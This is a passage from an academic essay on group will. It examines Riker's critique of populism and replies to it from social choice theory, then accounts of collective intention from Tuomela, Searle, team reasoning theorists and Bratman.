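Riker's first premise is that the result of a vote depends on the voting rule as well as on what people want. Even an observer who knew the nine voters' true rankings could not predict the winner without knowing the rule. *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014) recounts one of Riker's real examples, in which scientists ranked possible spacecraft trajectories. Of four procedures applied to their rankings, two picked one set of trajectories and two picked another. Plurality voting would have picked a third.

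His second premise is that no rule is uniquely right, because every rule violates some reasonable standard of fairness or accuracy. If a procedure allows a cycle, there is no stable result, and if it prevents one, the result is arbitrary. *Can populism be defended?* explains that "arbitrary" here means the result cannot reflect the true structure of people's preferences, not that it is random. Riker added that voters can misreport their preferences and politicians can manipulate the agenda. Since we usually see only the votes, we seldom know when this has happened.

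Riker concluded that there is no will of the people apart from the procedure that produces a result. Populism therefore fails, he wrote, "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty" (quoted in Ingham, 2013, *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*). He still thought elections were worth having because they let voters remove officials, rightly or wrongly, which helps protect the voters' liberty.

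The conclusion is too general for the premises. If all nine voters had ranked B first, every rule in the table would have chosen B, and the result could hardly be called an artefact of the procedure. Dependence on the rule is a problem only where reasonable rules disagree. The lack of a perfect rule also doesn't make all rules equally good. Plurality counts only first choices, which is why it elects an option that most of the nine voters consider the worst. How widely the conclusion applies therefore depends largely on how often real preferences produce cycles or conflicts between the better rules.

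### Single-peaked preferences

The economist Duncan Black described a case in which cycles cannot occur. Suppose A, B and C are a small, a medium and a large budget. A voter's preferences are single-peaked if she has a favourite size and likes budgets less the further they are from it in either direction. If all voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, and their number is odd, pairwise majority voting always produces a consistent ranking. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, whose favourite is in the middle when all the voters' favourites are ordered by size.

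The median voter's favourite budget defeats any smaller one because she and everyone who wants a larger budget than she does will vote against the smaller one, and together they are a majority. Any larger budget loses in the same way. In the nine-voter example, four favourites are at A, two at B and three at C, so the median voter, who is fifth along the line, favours B.

With three options, there is an easy test for single-peakedness: nobody may rank the middle option last. The nine voters pass, since none of them ranks B last. The three voters in the cycle fail however we arrange the options, because each option is somebody's last choice. People can pass the test while disagreeing completely about which option is best, provided that they see the options as lying along the same line. (Whether discussion tends to bring this about is a further question.)

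Single-peakedness answers only part of Riker's argument, however. The nine voters have single-peaked preferences, yet plurality still elects A and the runoff still elects C. Single-peakedness does give us a good reason to regard B as the group's choice, because B is the only option that would win a head-to-head majority vote against each of the others. B also wins under the Borda count. Riker could accept this and still say that we have chosen to treat head-to-head votes as important.

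Black's result also requires the options to lie on a single line. If voters care about both the size of the budget and how it is spent, there may be no option that beats all the others. Mackie argues that outcomes are still usually moderate. When voters anticipate later votes and act strategically, outcomes tend to fall in a small region near the centre of their preferences, called the uncovered set. Bianco and colleagues found that 93 per cent of the outcomes in a range of earlier voting experiments fell within this set.

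Mackie acknowledges that questions of pure distribution are an exception. For example, the three citizens must share the cost of 90 for a bridge. Anna and Bruno, a majority, prefer shares of 25, 25 and 40 for Anna, Bruno and Clara to equal shares. Anna and Clara prefer 20, 40 and 30 to that, and Bruno and Clara prefer 40, 32 and 18 to that. But Anna and Bruno prefer 30 each to this last division, which completes a cycle. Real legislatures often settle such disputes with a coalition of everyone. Mackie suggests this may be because members care about fairness. If so, they escape the cycle by wanting something other than the largest gain for themselves.

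### How common cycles are

Riker believed that cycles are almost universal but hard to detect. Early calculations, which assumed that every ranking is equally likely, supported him. With three voters and three options, 12 of the 216 combinations of strict rankings (about 6 per cent) produce a cycle. With many options, a cycle becomes almost certain.

Mackie replies that this assumption makes cycles as likely as they can be. Real people share a world and many concerns, so their rankings are correlated, and even a slight departure from the assumption makes cycles rarer as the number of voters grows. He reports that measurements of ordinary voters' preferences show no cycles or only trivial ones, and that common voting rules tend to agree on real data even though they diverge in invented examples. He also re-examined Riker's historical cases, including the votes in Congress on the Wilmot Proviso,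 an 1840s proposal to ban slavery in land taken from Mexico, and found no cycle there.

Kurrild-Klitgaard describes an apparent exception, the Romanian presidential election of 2009. Traian Basescu beat Mircea Geoana in the runoff by 50.33 to 49.66 per cent. Antonescu had failed to reach the runoff, but in polls that matched the leading candidates in pairs, a majority preferred him to Basescu. Another majority preferred Geoana to Antonescu, which completes a cycle. The analyst Warren Smith put the probability of a cycle above 99 per cent, though he published his analysis only online and relied on polls, not full rankings. Elections rarely produce the information needed to detect a cycle, so cycles may be somewhat more common than the known cases suggest.

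On balance, Mackie's evidence seems to defeat Riker's claim that democratic results are generally meaningless. But the evidence mainly concerns large electorates, so it does not show that every group has a will that can be read from its members' preferences. We can infer little from it about a committee of three that has to divide a sum of money, for example.

### The epistemic defence

In 1986, Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn rejected Riker's account of what populists believe. Riker assumed that populists think voting defines the general will, so two voting rules with different results would define two different wills. Coleman and Ferejohn suggest that a vote is only evidence of the general will, as on Grofman and Feld's reading of Rousseau. That evidence can be imperfect, and it may point to several options instead of one. Two voting rules can give different results even if there is a general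 will, just as two doctors can recommend different treatments even if there is a fact about what is wrong with the patient.

Some mathematical results support this defence. Christian List and Robert Goodin extended Condorcet's jury theorem to choices among several options. They found that when there is a correct answer and voters are competent, even plurality voting is fairly good at finding it, though the Borda count and pairwise comparisons do somewhat better. If the nine voters were trying to identify the safest of three bridge designs, the disagreement between the rules would only be a reason for caution.

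Mackie agrees that Riker was wrong but thinks the epistemic defence alone cannot show it. If cycles and manipulation were as common as Riker believed, votes would be poor evidence of anything, including a common good, so the defence relies on Mackie's own finding that both are rare. The defence also addresses a somewhat different question, since the summative account was about what people want, not what they judge to be correct.

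### Harsanyi's theorem

Arrow's framework uses only rankings, so a voter who slightly prefers A to B counts the same as one who would make great sacrifices to get A instead of B. Voters can supply more information by grading the options, for example as good, acceptable or poor, and the group can then rank the options by their median grades. With an odd number of voters, this method satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions that take grades as inputs, a possibility Arrow recognised late in life. But it works only if voters mean roughly the same thing by the grades. If "good" is high praise from one voter and faint praise from another, a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

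The economist John Harsanyi obtained a more precise result in 1955 by considering preferences over gambles. Suppose a voter likes A best and C least, and is indifferent between having B for certain and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of A and a 10 per cent chance of C. We can give A a utility of 1, C a utility of 0, and B a utility of 0.9. Someone whose preferences over gambles meet certain consistency conditions always favours the gamble with the higher average utility, weighted by probability.

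Harsanyi assumed that each individual's preferences over gambles are consistent in this sense and that the group's are too. He also assumed that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. It follows that the group's utility *W* for any option *x* is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking:

*W*(*x*) = *a*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *a*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*)

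Here *U*₁ is the first person's utility and *a*₁ is the weight it receives. If the group must also prefer one gamble to another whenever someone does and nobody has the opposite preference, all the weights can be positive. The group is indifferent whenever all the individuals are, so its utility can depend only on theirs. For each individual, the utility of tossing a coin between two gambles is the average of the two gambles' utilities, and the same must hold for the group. Only a weighted sum plus a constant meets this condition for all such mixtures, so the group's utility must take that form.

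The three voters in the cycle show what the extra information can do. The utilities below are consistent with their rankings, and all three voters have equal weight.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Voter 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The cycle is gone, and the group ranks B first, C second and A third. But each voter's utility scale is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Doubling all of voter 3's utilities changes none of her preferences, even over gambles, yet it changes the sums to 1.4 for A, 1.9 for B and 2.5 for C, which puts C first.

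To get a definite result, someone must decide how much a gain to one person counts against a loss to another. Arrow thought that such comparisons make no sense, because utility is "a psychic magnitude" in one person's mind. Amartya Sen proved that measuring the strength of each person's preferences is not enough to escape an impossibility result like Arrow's unless those strengths can be compared between persons. Running everyone's scale from 0 to 1, as the table does, gives someone who barely cares which option wins as much influence as someone who will lose her home if C wins. Arrow's position seems too strong, since people make rough comparisons of this kind every day, for instance when they give up a seat to someone who looks exhausted. But somebody has to judge how the gains and losses compare, because the preferences alone do not determine it.

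Harsanyi's assumption that the group's preferences over gambles are consistent is also open to question. If Anna and Bruno need the same medicine equally and there is only one dose, many people would rather toss a coin than give it to Anna, but an equally weighted sum of their utilities is the same either way. The economist Peter Diamond concluded that a fair group need not satisfy Harsanyi's assumption. More importantly for a theory of group will, Harsanyi assumed that the group has consistent preferences and derived their form, so his theorem cannot show that a collection of people has any preferences as a group.

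### What a coherent sum still lacks

Suppose everyone accepts the weights and a statistician calculates the sum. She now has a consistent ranking, but the group has not decided anything, just as the philosophy department's seventeen rankings did not fill its vacancy.

Consistency is not enough to give a group a will of its own, as List's discussion of prediction markets shows. In such a market, people can buy one bet that pays a dollar if a candidate wins and another that pays a dollar if she loses. If the bets cost 60 and 30 cents, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of collecting a dollar. Traders who notice this will bid up the prices until they add up to a dollar. The prices then resemble one person's consistent beliefs, but they are a by-product of many people trying to make money, and there is no need to suppose that the market is an agent.

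A sum of preferences also changes as soon as the preferences do. If the two voters who put B first come to prefer A, the majority for B over A disappears, and neither voter has broken a promise, since ranking B first did not commit them to it. But if one of the friends who settled on Banff drives to another campsite on Friday because she now likes it better, the others can complain that this is not what they decided.

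## Intending as a "we"

The friends who settled on Banff each intend to go, and each thinks of the trip as something they will do together. In Sellars's terms, each has the we-intention "we will go to Banff". Perhaps a group has a will when its members have matching we-intentions. That depends on what a we-intention is, and especially on whether ordinary intentions and beliefs are enough to make one.

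### Doing one's part

The Finnish philosophers Tuomela and Miller (1988), in *We-intentions*, gave an analysis that uses only ordinary intentions and beliefs. Suppose Maya and Tom are going to paint a fence. Maya we-intends to paint it with Tom if she meets three conditions:

1. She intends to do her part of the painting.
2. She believes that the painting can succeed, which includes believing that Tom will do his part.
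3. She believes that she and Tom mutually believe this.

Mutual belief has the same layers as common knowledge, except that the beliefs may be false. Maya doesn't have to intend Tom's brushwork, which is up to him. All three conditions concern her own state of mind. Tuomela later added that Maya and Tom have a joint intention if both have the we-intention and mutually believe that they do.

Searle objected with the example of a graduating class at a business school. The students have all learned Adam Smith's theory that people who pursue their own profit end up benefiting everyone, as if guided by an invisible hand. Each graduate intends to get as rich as he can and thereby to do his part in helping humanity. He believes that the others will do the same, that the plan will work, and that they all believe this. The graduates seem to meet the three conditions, yet they compete with one another,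 and it is implausible that they are acting together. Searle compared them with a class who make a pact on graduation day to help humanity in this way. The second class does have a collective intention, although its members pursue the same selfish careers.

Searle concluded that the first class lacks cooperation. We might try to add it by requiring each graduate to intend his part *in a joint action*, but then the analysis uses the notion it was meant to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tuomela answered that he regarded we-intentions as irreducible and had wanted only to show how their elements fit together. This makes the circularity harmless, but the analysis then cannot tell us what the first class would have to add to act together. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Shared Agency* mentions a more ambitious reply. Someone who claims only that joint action consists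 of individuals and their attitudes, and nothing more, can allow those individuals to have thoughts about acting together, even if he cannot define "together" in other terms.

Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, argue that the three conditions fit not only the graduates but almost any Nash equilibrium, in which each person's choice is best for them given what the others choose. In one of their examples, two people want the same resource. If both offer to share, each gets 2. If one demands everything and the other backs down, the first gets 3 and the second gets 0. If both fight, each loses 5. Suppose everyone knows that the first person always makes the demand and the second always backs down. Each then intends to do what he usually does, believes that the other will too, and believes that they both expect this. Yet the person who backs down is not engaged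 in a joint project with the one who bullies him.

Tuomela and Miller also required each person to act *in order that* the participants succeed in the joint action. Gold and Sugden accept that this requirement may exclude some cases, such as two fishermen who each overfish because it is in their own interest whatever the other does, but they find it unclear how it excludes the bully and his victim.

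### Searle's primitive we-intention

Searle holds that a we-intention is a basic kind of intention, which no combination of "I intend" and "I believe" can produce. He wanted this view to respect two constraints, which Ludwig quotes. The first is that society consists only of individuals, so there can be no group mind. The second is that what a person intends cannot depend on whether he is right about what is going on around him.

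Suppose Jones and Smith are making a hollandaise sauce together, with Jones stirring while Smith pours. According to Searle, Jones's intention is that *we* make the sauce by means of *my* stirring, and Smith has a corresponding intention about pouring. Separate intentions to stir and to pour wouldn't be enough, since Jones might merely have noticed Smith pouring and taken advantage of it. Searle compares Jones's intention to an intention to fire a gun by means of pulling the trigger. Jones's stirring is likewise his means of contributing to what "we" are doing.

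The second constraint implies that I can have a we-intention that nobody else shares. Suppose I see you leaning on a stalled car and start pushing, intending that we push it together. I have a we-intention even if you are only stretching your calves before a run, or if I am hallucinating and nobody else is there. Similarly, someone who reaches for a glass that isn't there still intends to pick it up, but fails. Searle can say that I, too, intended to push the car with you but failed.

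The consequence does show, however, that a we-intention of Searle's kind is not a shared intention, because one person can have it alone. Searle says little about what else is needed. Ludwig gives a counterexample to the view that we share an intention whenever each of us has a matching one. Jules, Jim and Jill are inmates of three widely separated institutions for the criminally insane. Each happens to dream that an angel has assigned him or her to a secret team that must blow up the Golden Gate Bridge. Each is to mine a different part of the bridge, and none is to know who the others are. All three escape, plant their explosives without meeting, and by coincidence set them off at about the same time. Their intentions match and their explosives destroy the bridge, but they do not intentionally destroy it together.

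Ludwig also doubts that a special kind of intention is involved. If you are pushing a car alone and a stranger comes to help, you now believe that the two of you are pushing it, you accept his help, and you intend to go on pushing with him. It seems implausible that your intention has also changed from one psychological type to another. Ludwig therefore looks for the difference in what people intend, as Bratman does. Gold and Sugden object that Searle's account doesn't exclude the bully and his victim either, unless we already know which cases count as cooperation. Searle says that a we-intention implies cooperation towards a collective goal, but he explains neither idea.

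The inmates lack any real connection with one another, and an account of a group's will needs to include such a connection. Searle's we-intention may well describe what each participant contributes. But if every member of a department had a we-intention about filling the vacancy and no contact with the others, the department would still not have decided anything.

### Private persons and group members

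Tuomela's later work turned from single intentions to the point of view from which people have them. A person has an attitude in the *I-mode* if she has it as a private person, and in the *we-mode* if she has it as a group member. I-mode attitudes can be unselfish, and group members can have them too. Two members of a choir may both attend every rehearsal, one because she personally wants the concert to be good, and the other because the choir has decided to give it and he belongs to the choir. Both serve the choir, but her commitment is to a goal of her own. If both stopped caring about the concert, she would lose her reason to come, but he would have to ask whether the choir still had a reason to give it.

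Unlike Searle, Tuomela held that a participant can have a we-intention only if the others have a corresponding one. The deceived car-pusher therefore doesn't have one, even if he thinks he does. In the we-mode, the members must also act for a reason that they share as a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for any such requirement, since legislators from rival parties can pass a law together even when each finds the other's motives unacceptable. Tuomela could reply that they share a reason as legislators, such as the need to have some law on the matter, and keep their incompatible reasons as private persons or party members. The reply is plausible for a working parliament, though it leaves the shared reason with rather little content.

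The distinction would be more informative with an account of how people reason differently when they think as group members. A few economists and philosophers offered one while working on a problem in game theory.

### What should we do?

In the Hi-Lo game, two people each choose High or Low without communicating. These are the results:

| | The other chooses High | The other chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
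| You choose High | 2 each | 0 each |
| You choose Low | 0 each | 1 each |

Colman and Gold (2017), in *Team reasoning*, illustrate the game with a fire. Two children are trapped in one room of a burning building and a third child in another. Two neighbours have entered separately, and each knows the other is inside. A rescue from either room needs both neighbours, and each has time to try only one room. Obviously both should go to the room with two children.

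Ordinary game theory cannot show that both players should choose High. It assumes that each player does what she judges best given what she expects the other to do, and that this is common knowledge. Each player does best by matching the other's choice, so I must predict your choice before I can make mine. You are in the same position, so you will choose High only if you predict that I will. Both High–High and Low–Low are Nash equilibria, and nothing in the theory favours the first. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten once simply added a rule that rational players choose the equilibrium that is better for everyone, but they admitted that this explained nothing, and Harsanyi soon dropped it.

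One obvious way to justify choosing High is to treat your two choices as equally likely, since I have no idea what you will do, but this fails if we are both perfectly rational. On that assumption, High gives me an average of 1 and Low only 0.5. But if that reasoning is sound, you can follow it too, so you will certainly choose High, which contradicts the assumption. The argument can still work for players who are less than perfectly rational, but Gold and Sugden find it unsatisfactory to need imperfect rationality to explain success in so simple a game.

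Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) show in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* that concern for the other player doesn't help either. Suppose I give my own payoff a weight of 0.6 and yours a weight of 0.4. When we both choose High, the outcome is still worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2 to me. Every other cell in the table also keeps its value, because our payoffs are always equal, so even two perfect altruists would face the same problem as two egoists.

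Altruism cannot solve Hi-Lo, but it can make people cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 4 and the other gets 1. A selfish player does better by defecting whatever the other does. But if each player again gives a weight of 0.6 to his own payoff and 0.4 to the other's, he does better by cooperating whatever the other does. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 2.8. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 2.2 and defecting 2.

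Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and others propose a solution in which each player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" Of the four combinations of choices, High–High is plainly the best for the two of them, so each player does her part of it. Gold and Sugden set out this *team reasoning* as an argument with explicit premises. The first premise is that I belong to a certain group. The others are that it is common knowledge in the group that each member identifies with it, that each wants to achieve a certain objective as fully as possible, and that one combination of actions achieves it best. The conclusion is that I should do my part of that combination. Gold and Sugden use "identify with a group" to mean thinking of it as a single agent pursuing a single objective.

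Gold and Sugden propose that a collective intention is one that results from team reasoning. It is still a state of one person's mind, but she can reach it in this way only by thinking of the group as an agent. The same behaviour can therefore occur with or without a collective intention. If two players each guess that the other is equally likely to choose either option, both will choose High without having a collective intention. If they reason as a team, they will also choose High, but each will have a collective intention.

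This account handles the earlier cases well. The bully asks what is best for him given that his victim will back down, so his intention is individual, as is his victim's. The graduates in the first class each ask how to get rich, while those who made the pact ask what they should all do and conclude that each should get rich. The inmates reason about "us", but they have no common knowledge, because a dream gave each of them a belief that only happened to be true. Each may have something like Searle's we-intention, but they do not reason as a team.

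Team reasoning does not always produce an answer. If High and Low both yielded 2, neither combination would be uniquely best. The members also need to agree on the group's objective, which raises the problem of comparing one person's gains with another's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, mutual cooperation gives the pair a total of 6, against 5 if one exploits the other. If the lone defector received 7 instead of 4, exploitation would give the larger total, 8. The pair would then need some basis other than team reasoning for deciding whether they wanted the largest total.

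### Evidence from experiments

People easily coordinate on High in Hi-Lo. Gold and Sugden report an experiment in which 56 students played two versions for money, with neutral labels on the choices. High paid ten times as much as Low in one version, and the ratio was only 10 to 9 in the other. In each version, 54 of the 56 chose High. Team reasoning predicts this, but so does the assumption that each player expects the other to choose High or Low with equal probability, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

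Colman and colleagues ran a harder test with games in which team reasoning and ordinary game theory lead to different choices. Each game had only one Nash equilibrium, and some other outcome was better for both players. In the first experiment, 81 participants, mostly students, read realistic stories with five options for each player. Each participant earned between £4 and £13, depending on the result of one randomly chosen game. The second experiment used abstract games with three options. In both experiments, when the two theories led to different choices, most players preferred the choice that was best for the pair to the one based on game theory.

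*Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory*, a published comment on these experiments, accepts only part of this conclusion. It points out that the games in the first experiment were "decomposable", meaning that each choice adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff whatever the other player does. Someone who simply likes both players to do well can therefore pick the best option without asking what "we" should do. The second experiment does favour team reasoning over Nash equilibrium, but the comment argues that a mixture of players fits the data best. Some reason as a team, while others behave as *cognitive hierarchy theory* describes, guessing other players' first inclinations, before any deliberation, and responding to that guess.

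Later experiments also support a mixed picture. In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) tested the same two theories in games where people try to coordinate. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. They concluded, partly from questionnaires, that how people reason depends on the context of the decision. In *Focal points revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) designed games to separate team reasoning from the idea that players expect one another to choose at random, and their results were inconsistent with that idea.

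These results don't clearly exclude another individualist explanation, which is that people may expect others to choose as they do. A Hi-Lo player who believes this expects to get 2 by choosing High and 1 by choosing Low, so she has a reason to choose High without thinking of the pair as an agent. Overall, the experiments make it likely that some people sometimes reason as a team. They do not show that people usually coordinate this way, and no choice in a game directly reveals the reasoning behind it.

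### Who counts as "us"

The theory assumes that the players already identify with a group, but its supporters disagree about why they would. When strangers play the Prisoner's Dilemma once and anonymously in experiments, typically 40 to 50 per cent cooperate. If the cooperators are thinking as "we", the theory's supporters need to explain why the others are not.

Bacharach thought that people do not choose to identify with a group. A "we" frame either comes to mind or it doesn't, though it is more likely to when everyone can see that they would all gain by acting together. A person who thinks in this way must allow for the chance that the other does not. Suppose two players value mutual cooperation at 6 for the pair, mutual defection at 4, and cooperation by only one of them at 3. Under a rule that whoever thinks as "we" cooperates and anyone else defects, the pair does better on average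 than under mutual defection only if each player has a more than 50 per cent chance of thinking this way. At 80 per cent the rule is worth about 5 on average. At 40 per cent it is worth only about 3.8, so a team reasoner should defect too.

Other theorists hold that we can have reasons to identify with one group rather than another. Donald Regan, a utilitarian, thought each of us ought to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating, to produce the best results for the world. Susan Hurley wanted people to ask which unit of agency would be best in the circumstances and to help bring it about. Elizabeth Anderson argues that what it is rational for people to do depends on who they take themselves to be. She thinks we morally ought to identify with a community of all human beings, but admits she has no argument that doing so is rationally required.

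In Sugden's version, a team reasoner is ready to do her part in pursuing the group's objective, but only if she has assurance, meaning reason to believe that the others will do theirs. Gold and Sugden compare this to an international treaty that comes into force once enough countries have ratified it. A country that ratifies early has committed itself but does not yet have to act. The assurance needn't come from an explicit agreement. Where people regularly give directions to strangers, for example, each can see that others are willing to do so.

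People may also become a team by committing themselves to it. The philosopher Martin Hollis read Rousseau's social contract this way, as the moment when separate individuals begin to act as one body. Gilbert's theory also bases the group on commitment.

These accounts disagree about the friend who drives to another campsite on Friday. If identifying with the group is only a way of seeing the situation, she may have stopped seeing the trip as "ours". The others would then have lost a teammate, but it is hard to see what they could blame her for. Their complaint makes sense only if she owed them something, and team reasoning alone does not explain why she would.

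## Shared intention as interlocking plans

Michael Bratman bases his theory of shared intention on plans, starting with those a person makes alone. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* gives the example of a trip he plans to Boston next month to see his sister. Once he has decided to go, he has to get a ticket, and he can stop thinking about a trip to Paris at the same time. He can leave open how he will get from the airport to her house. Most human plans are partial in this way, because people can't work out every detail in advance and often don't yet know enough to try. A rational planner finds the necessary means in time, avoids plans that he can't carry out together, and doesn't reconsider his decision without new information.

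Bratman conjectures that people who can plan like this need only a few further things to act together, and that they don't need a group mind or a special kind of attitude such as Searle's we-intention.

### What each person intends

Bratman first asks what a shared intention is for. His answer is that it coordinates people's actions and planning, and gives them a framework for bargaining when they disagree. He then looks for intentions of individuals that would have these effects.

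Suppose Maya and Tom are going to paint a house. It would not be enough for each to intend a part of the work. If Maya intends only to paint the front and Tom only to paint the back, neither is under any pressure to see to the sides. The legal philosopher Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, illustrates the point with a couple who are cooking dinner. One intends to make a side dish and the other a cake, and nobody cooks the main course. Bratman therefore gives each person an intention about the whole activity. In his recent version, Maya and Tom share an intention to paint the house if they meet five conditions:

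1. Each intends that they paint the house.
2. Each intends that they do so partly by way of the other's intention that they paint it.
3. Each intends that they do so by responding to one another and by way of sub-plans that mesh. (Sub-plans are their more detailed plans for the job, and they mesh if Maya and Tom can carry out all of them together.)
4. Other things being equal, each will keep the intention if, and only if, the other does.
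5. All of this is out in the open between them.

The earlier version that Shapiro discusses has no separate fourth condition, and the fifth requires common knowledge. The fourth might hold, for example, because painting alone would be no fun, because the job needs two people, or because Maya and Tom have exchanged promises. Bratman doesn't think promises are essential, and he denies that sharing an intention always creates obligations.

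Under these conditions, the ordinary norms of planning also govern how each person treats the other's part in the activity. Maya intends that she and Tom paint the house, with Tom doing some of the painting. If Tom needs someone to hold the ladder, she has to hold it or find some other way for him to reach the wall, since otherwise she is neglecting a means to something she intends. She also has to avoid anything that would stop him from working. If she merely intended to paint her own wall and expected him to paint his, these norms would not require her to help him with the ladder.

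For Maya and Tom to paint the house together intentionally, their intentions must also lead to the painting in the right way, with each adjusting to the other. Bratman contrasts this with what he calls prepackaged cooperation. Two singers might plan a duet together and then each come in at the agreed times by looking at a watch instead of listening to each other. On Bratman's account, they would not be singing together in the full sense.

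### Red paint or blue

Suppose Maya plans to paint the whole house red and Tom plans to paint it all blue. Their sub-plans clash, but the third condition requires only that they *intend* them to mesh. As Bratman (2014) notes, the sub-plans may not mesh yet, and the intention to make them mesh can frame the bargaining. Maya and Tom have settled that they will paint the house but not what colour. If neither is willing to look for a compromise, they fail the third condition. Each may still say "we are going to paint the house", but they don't share an intention to do it.

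Deception can violate the same condition without open disagreement. In Shapiro's kitchen example, one cook wants to deglaze a pan with water and the other with wine. While the first isn't looking, the second replaces the water in the measuring cup with wine, which the first then adds to the pan. Both intend that they cook dinner, and both contribute intentionally, but the second cook does not intend their sub-plans to mesh.

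If Maya and Tom haven't settled who buys the paint, their plan usually has a gap rather than a clash. If Maya learns that Tom isn't going to buy it, her intention that they paint the house gives her a reason to buy it herself or ask him to. If both plan to buy it, both can do so, but one of them will waste money. They are more likely to notice either problem if their intentions are out in the open. If each had heard of the other's intention only through a neighbour, they might not think to discuss who buys the paint.

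Coercion can violate different conditions, depending on how it works. Bratman imagines someone who intends that "we" go to San Francisco by throwing the other person into the boot of a car, which he calls the "mafia sense" of going together. Similarly, if Maya seized Tom's wrist and moved the brush for him, they would fail the second condition, because the painting would not come about through Tom's intention.

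Threats are harder to exclude. If Maya threatens to reveal a secret unless Tom helps, he may decide to help, discuss the colour with her, and go on painting for as long as she does. They could then meet all five conditions. Bratman apparently accepts that someone can be coerced into a shared intention, since he mentions such cases as a difficulty for the view that shared intentions always involve obligations. If Maya also used the threat to dictate the colour, she would no longer be responding to Tom's plans, and the third condition would fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a sufficiently manipulative motive might also prevent an activity from being shared. But in general, a shared intention is not evidence that everyone came to it freely.

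People can share an intention without having the same reasons for it. In Bratman's example, one person wants to paint the house because he can't stand the colour, and the other because he can't stand the mildew. They can still plan the work together. Bratman thinks this matters for liberal politics, where citizens with different values have to act together.

### Can Maya intend what Tom will do?

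Velleman's puzzle about the sofa also applies to the first condition. Maya can settle whether she paints, but whether *they* paint is partly up to Tom. Sellars had already seen a version of this problem, since he held that people can intend only what they take to be up to them. One possible solution is to distinguish intending *to* do something from intending *that* something happen. I can intend that the door be closed even if somebody else will close it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sellars thought this solution failed. He argued that to intend that something happen is to intend to make it happen, and that someone who tries to influence others as he might influence "sticks or stones" does not yet share an intention with them.

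Bratman's reply relies on prediction. I don't control the weather, but I can intend to work on my tan at the beach this afternoon if I can reasonably predict that it will be sunny. Likewise, Maya can intend that she and Tom paint the house if she can reasonably predict that he will intend it too. The fourth condition makes this prediction reasonable, because Tom will keep his intention as long as she keeps hers. Each person's intention then settles whether they paint the house by way of the other's free decision.

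Predicting what Tom will do does not make his action any less free, so Maya can rely on a prediction without treating him as a mere object. We constantly rely on friends to do what they have said they will do. A more serious limitation is that the reply explains how a shared intention persists better than how it begins. If Maya knows that Tom has been longing to paint the house for weeks, she can be confident that he will join in once she decides. If she has no idea what he wants, she has no basis for a prediction and will have to ask him.

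Velleman starts from just such a conversation, in which one person says, "I'll go for a walk if you will", and the other answers, "Then I will." Velleman adopts Searle's account of an intention as a representation that causes an action by representing itself as causing it. He argues that a spoken sentence can fit this description, just as a state of mind can. For example, someone too lethargic to leave his armchair may announce "I'm going out for a walk" to get himself moving. If he stays where he is, he will have said something false, and his wish to avoid this may be enough to get him out of the door.

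In the conversation, each speaker's sentence can move him to walk only in combination with the other's. Neither decides for the other, or even decides unconditionally for himself, until both have spoken. Velleman concludes that the two sentences form a single intention that the speakers literally share. Because this intention consists of public words, he doesn't need to suppose that the speakers have a joint mind.

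Some philosophers doubt that such conditional intentions settle what people will do. If I will walk only if you will, and you will walk only if I will, we could both stay at home without going back on what we said. Velleman answers that each speaker's condition concerns the other's willingness, not the other's walking. "I'll go if you will" already expresses that willingness, so when the other replies "Then I will", both conditions are met. This works if the two speak, but if they kept their conditional intentions to themselves, each would still be waiting to learn whether the other was willing.

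Velleman acknowledges that the two solutions are compatible, and they seem to work best together. An exchange of words can create a shared intention when neither person could have predicted what the other would intend, and the dependence Bratman describes can keep that intention in place afterwards.

### Circularity and small children

Bratman's first condition for doing something together is that each person intends that "we" do it. The explanation would be circular if "we paint the house" already meant that we paint it as a joint project, so Bratman gives the words a neutral sense. In this sense, two strangers who happen to be on the same plane "travel together to Boston." A trip becomes joint by meeting all of Bratman's conditions, not through the meaning of "together" in the first.

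This works well for painting and travelling. A conversation is harder to describe neutrally, because people who aren't talking to each other intentionally are hardly having one. Perhaps we could describe it as an exchange of remarks, each prompted by the one before. Even if we can't find a neutral description for some activities, the theory could still explain how people come to share an intention to do many others.

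Another objection is that the conditions demand too much thought. The second and third require intentions about another person's intentions. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen pointed out that small children do things together before they can think about other people's minds in such a sophisticated way. Stephen Butterfill, another philosopher, developed the objection. Some researchers think that acting together helps children come to understand other minds. If acting together always required the intentions that Bratman describes, children would need much of this understanding before they could begin to acquire it.

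Bratman has two replies. The first is that the complicated contents may be only implicit. Maya may consciously think only "we're painting the house", yet be disposed to adjust when Tom changes his plans and to be annoyed with herself when she gets in his way. This is plausible for adults. It is less clear that the reply works for a two-year-old, who could be disposed to adjust to someone's movements without grasping his intentions.

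He also replies that he claims only to have found *sufficient* conditions for sharing an intention. Other psychological mechanisms might also produce shared intentions, in children or even in adults. This answers the objection but leaves us without an account of what the children are doing. The gap matters less for a theory of a group's will, because the members of a department or a parliament can certainly think about one another's plans.

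### "We painted a house"

If Bratman is right, Maya and Tom can share an intention without there being a third agent, the group, that has it. Ludwig's analysis of plural sentences explains how "we painted a house" can also be true without such an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he treats the plural subject as a way of talking about each member of the group, and combines this with Donald Davidson's view that sentences about actions are about events. "Maya painted a house" then means that there was an event of painting a house and that Maya was its agent.

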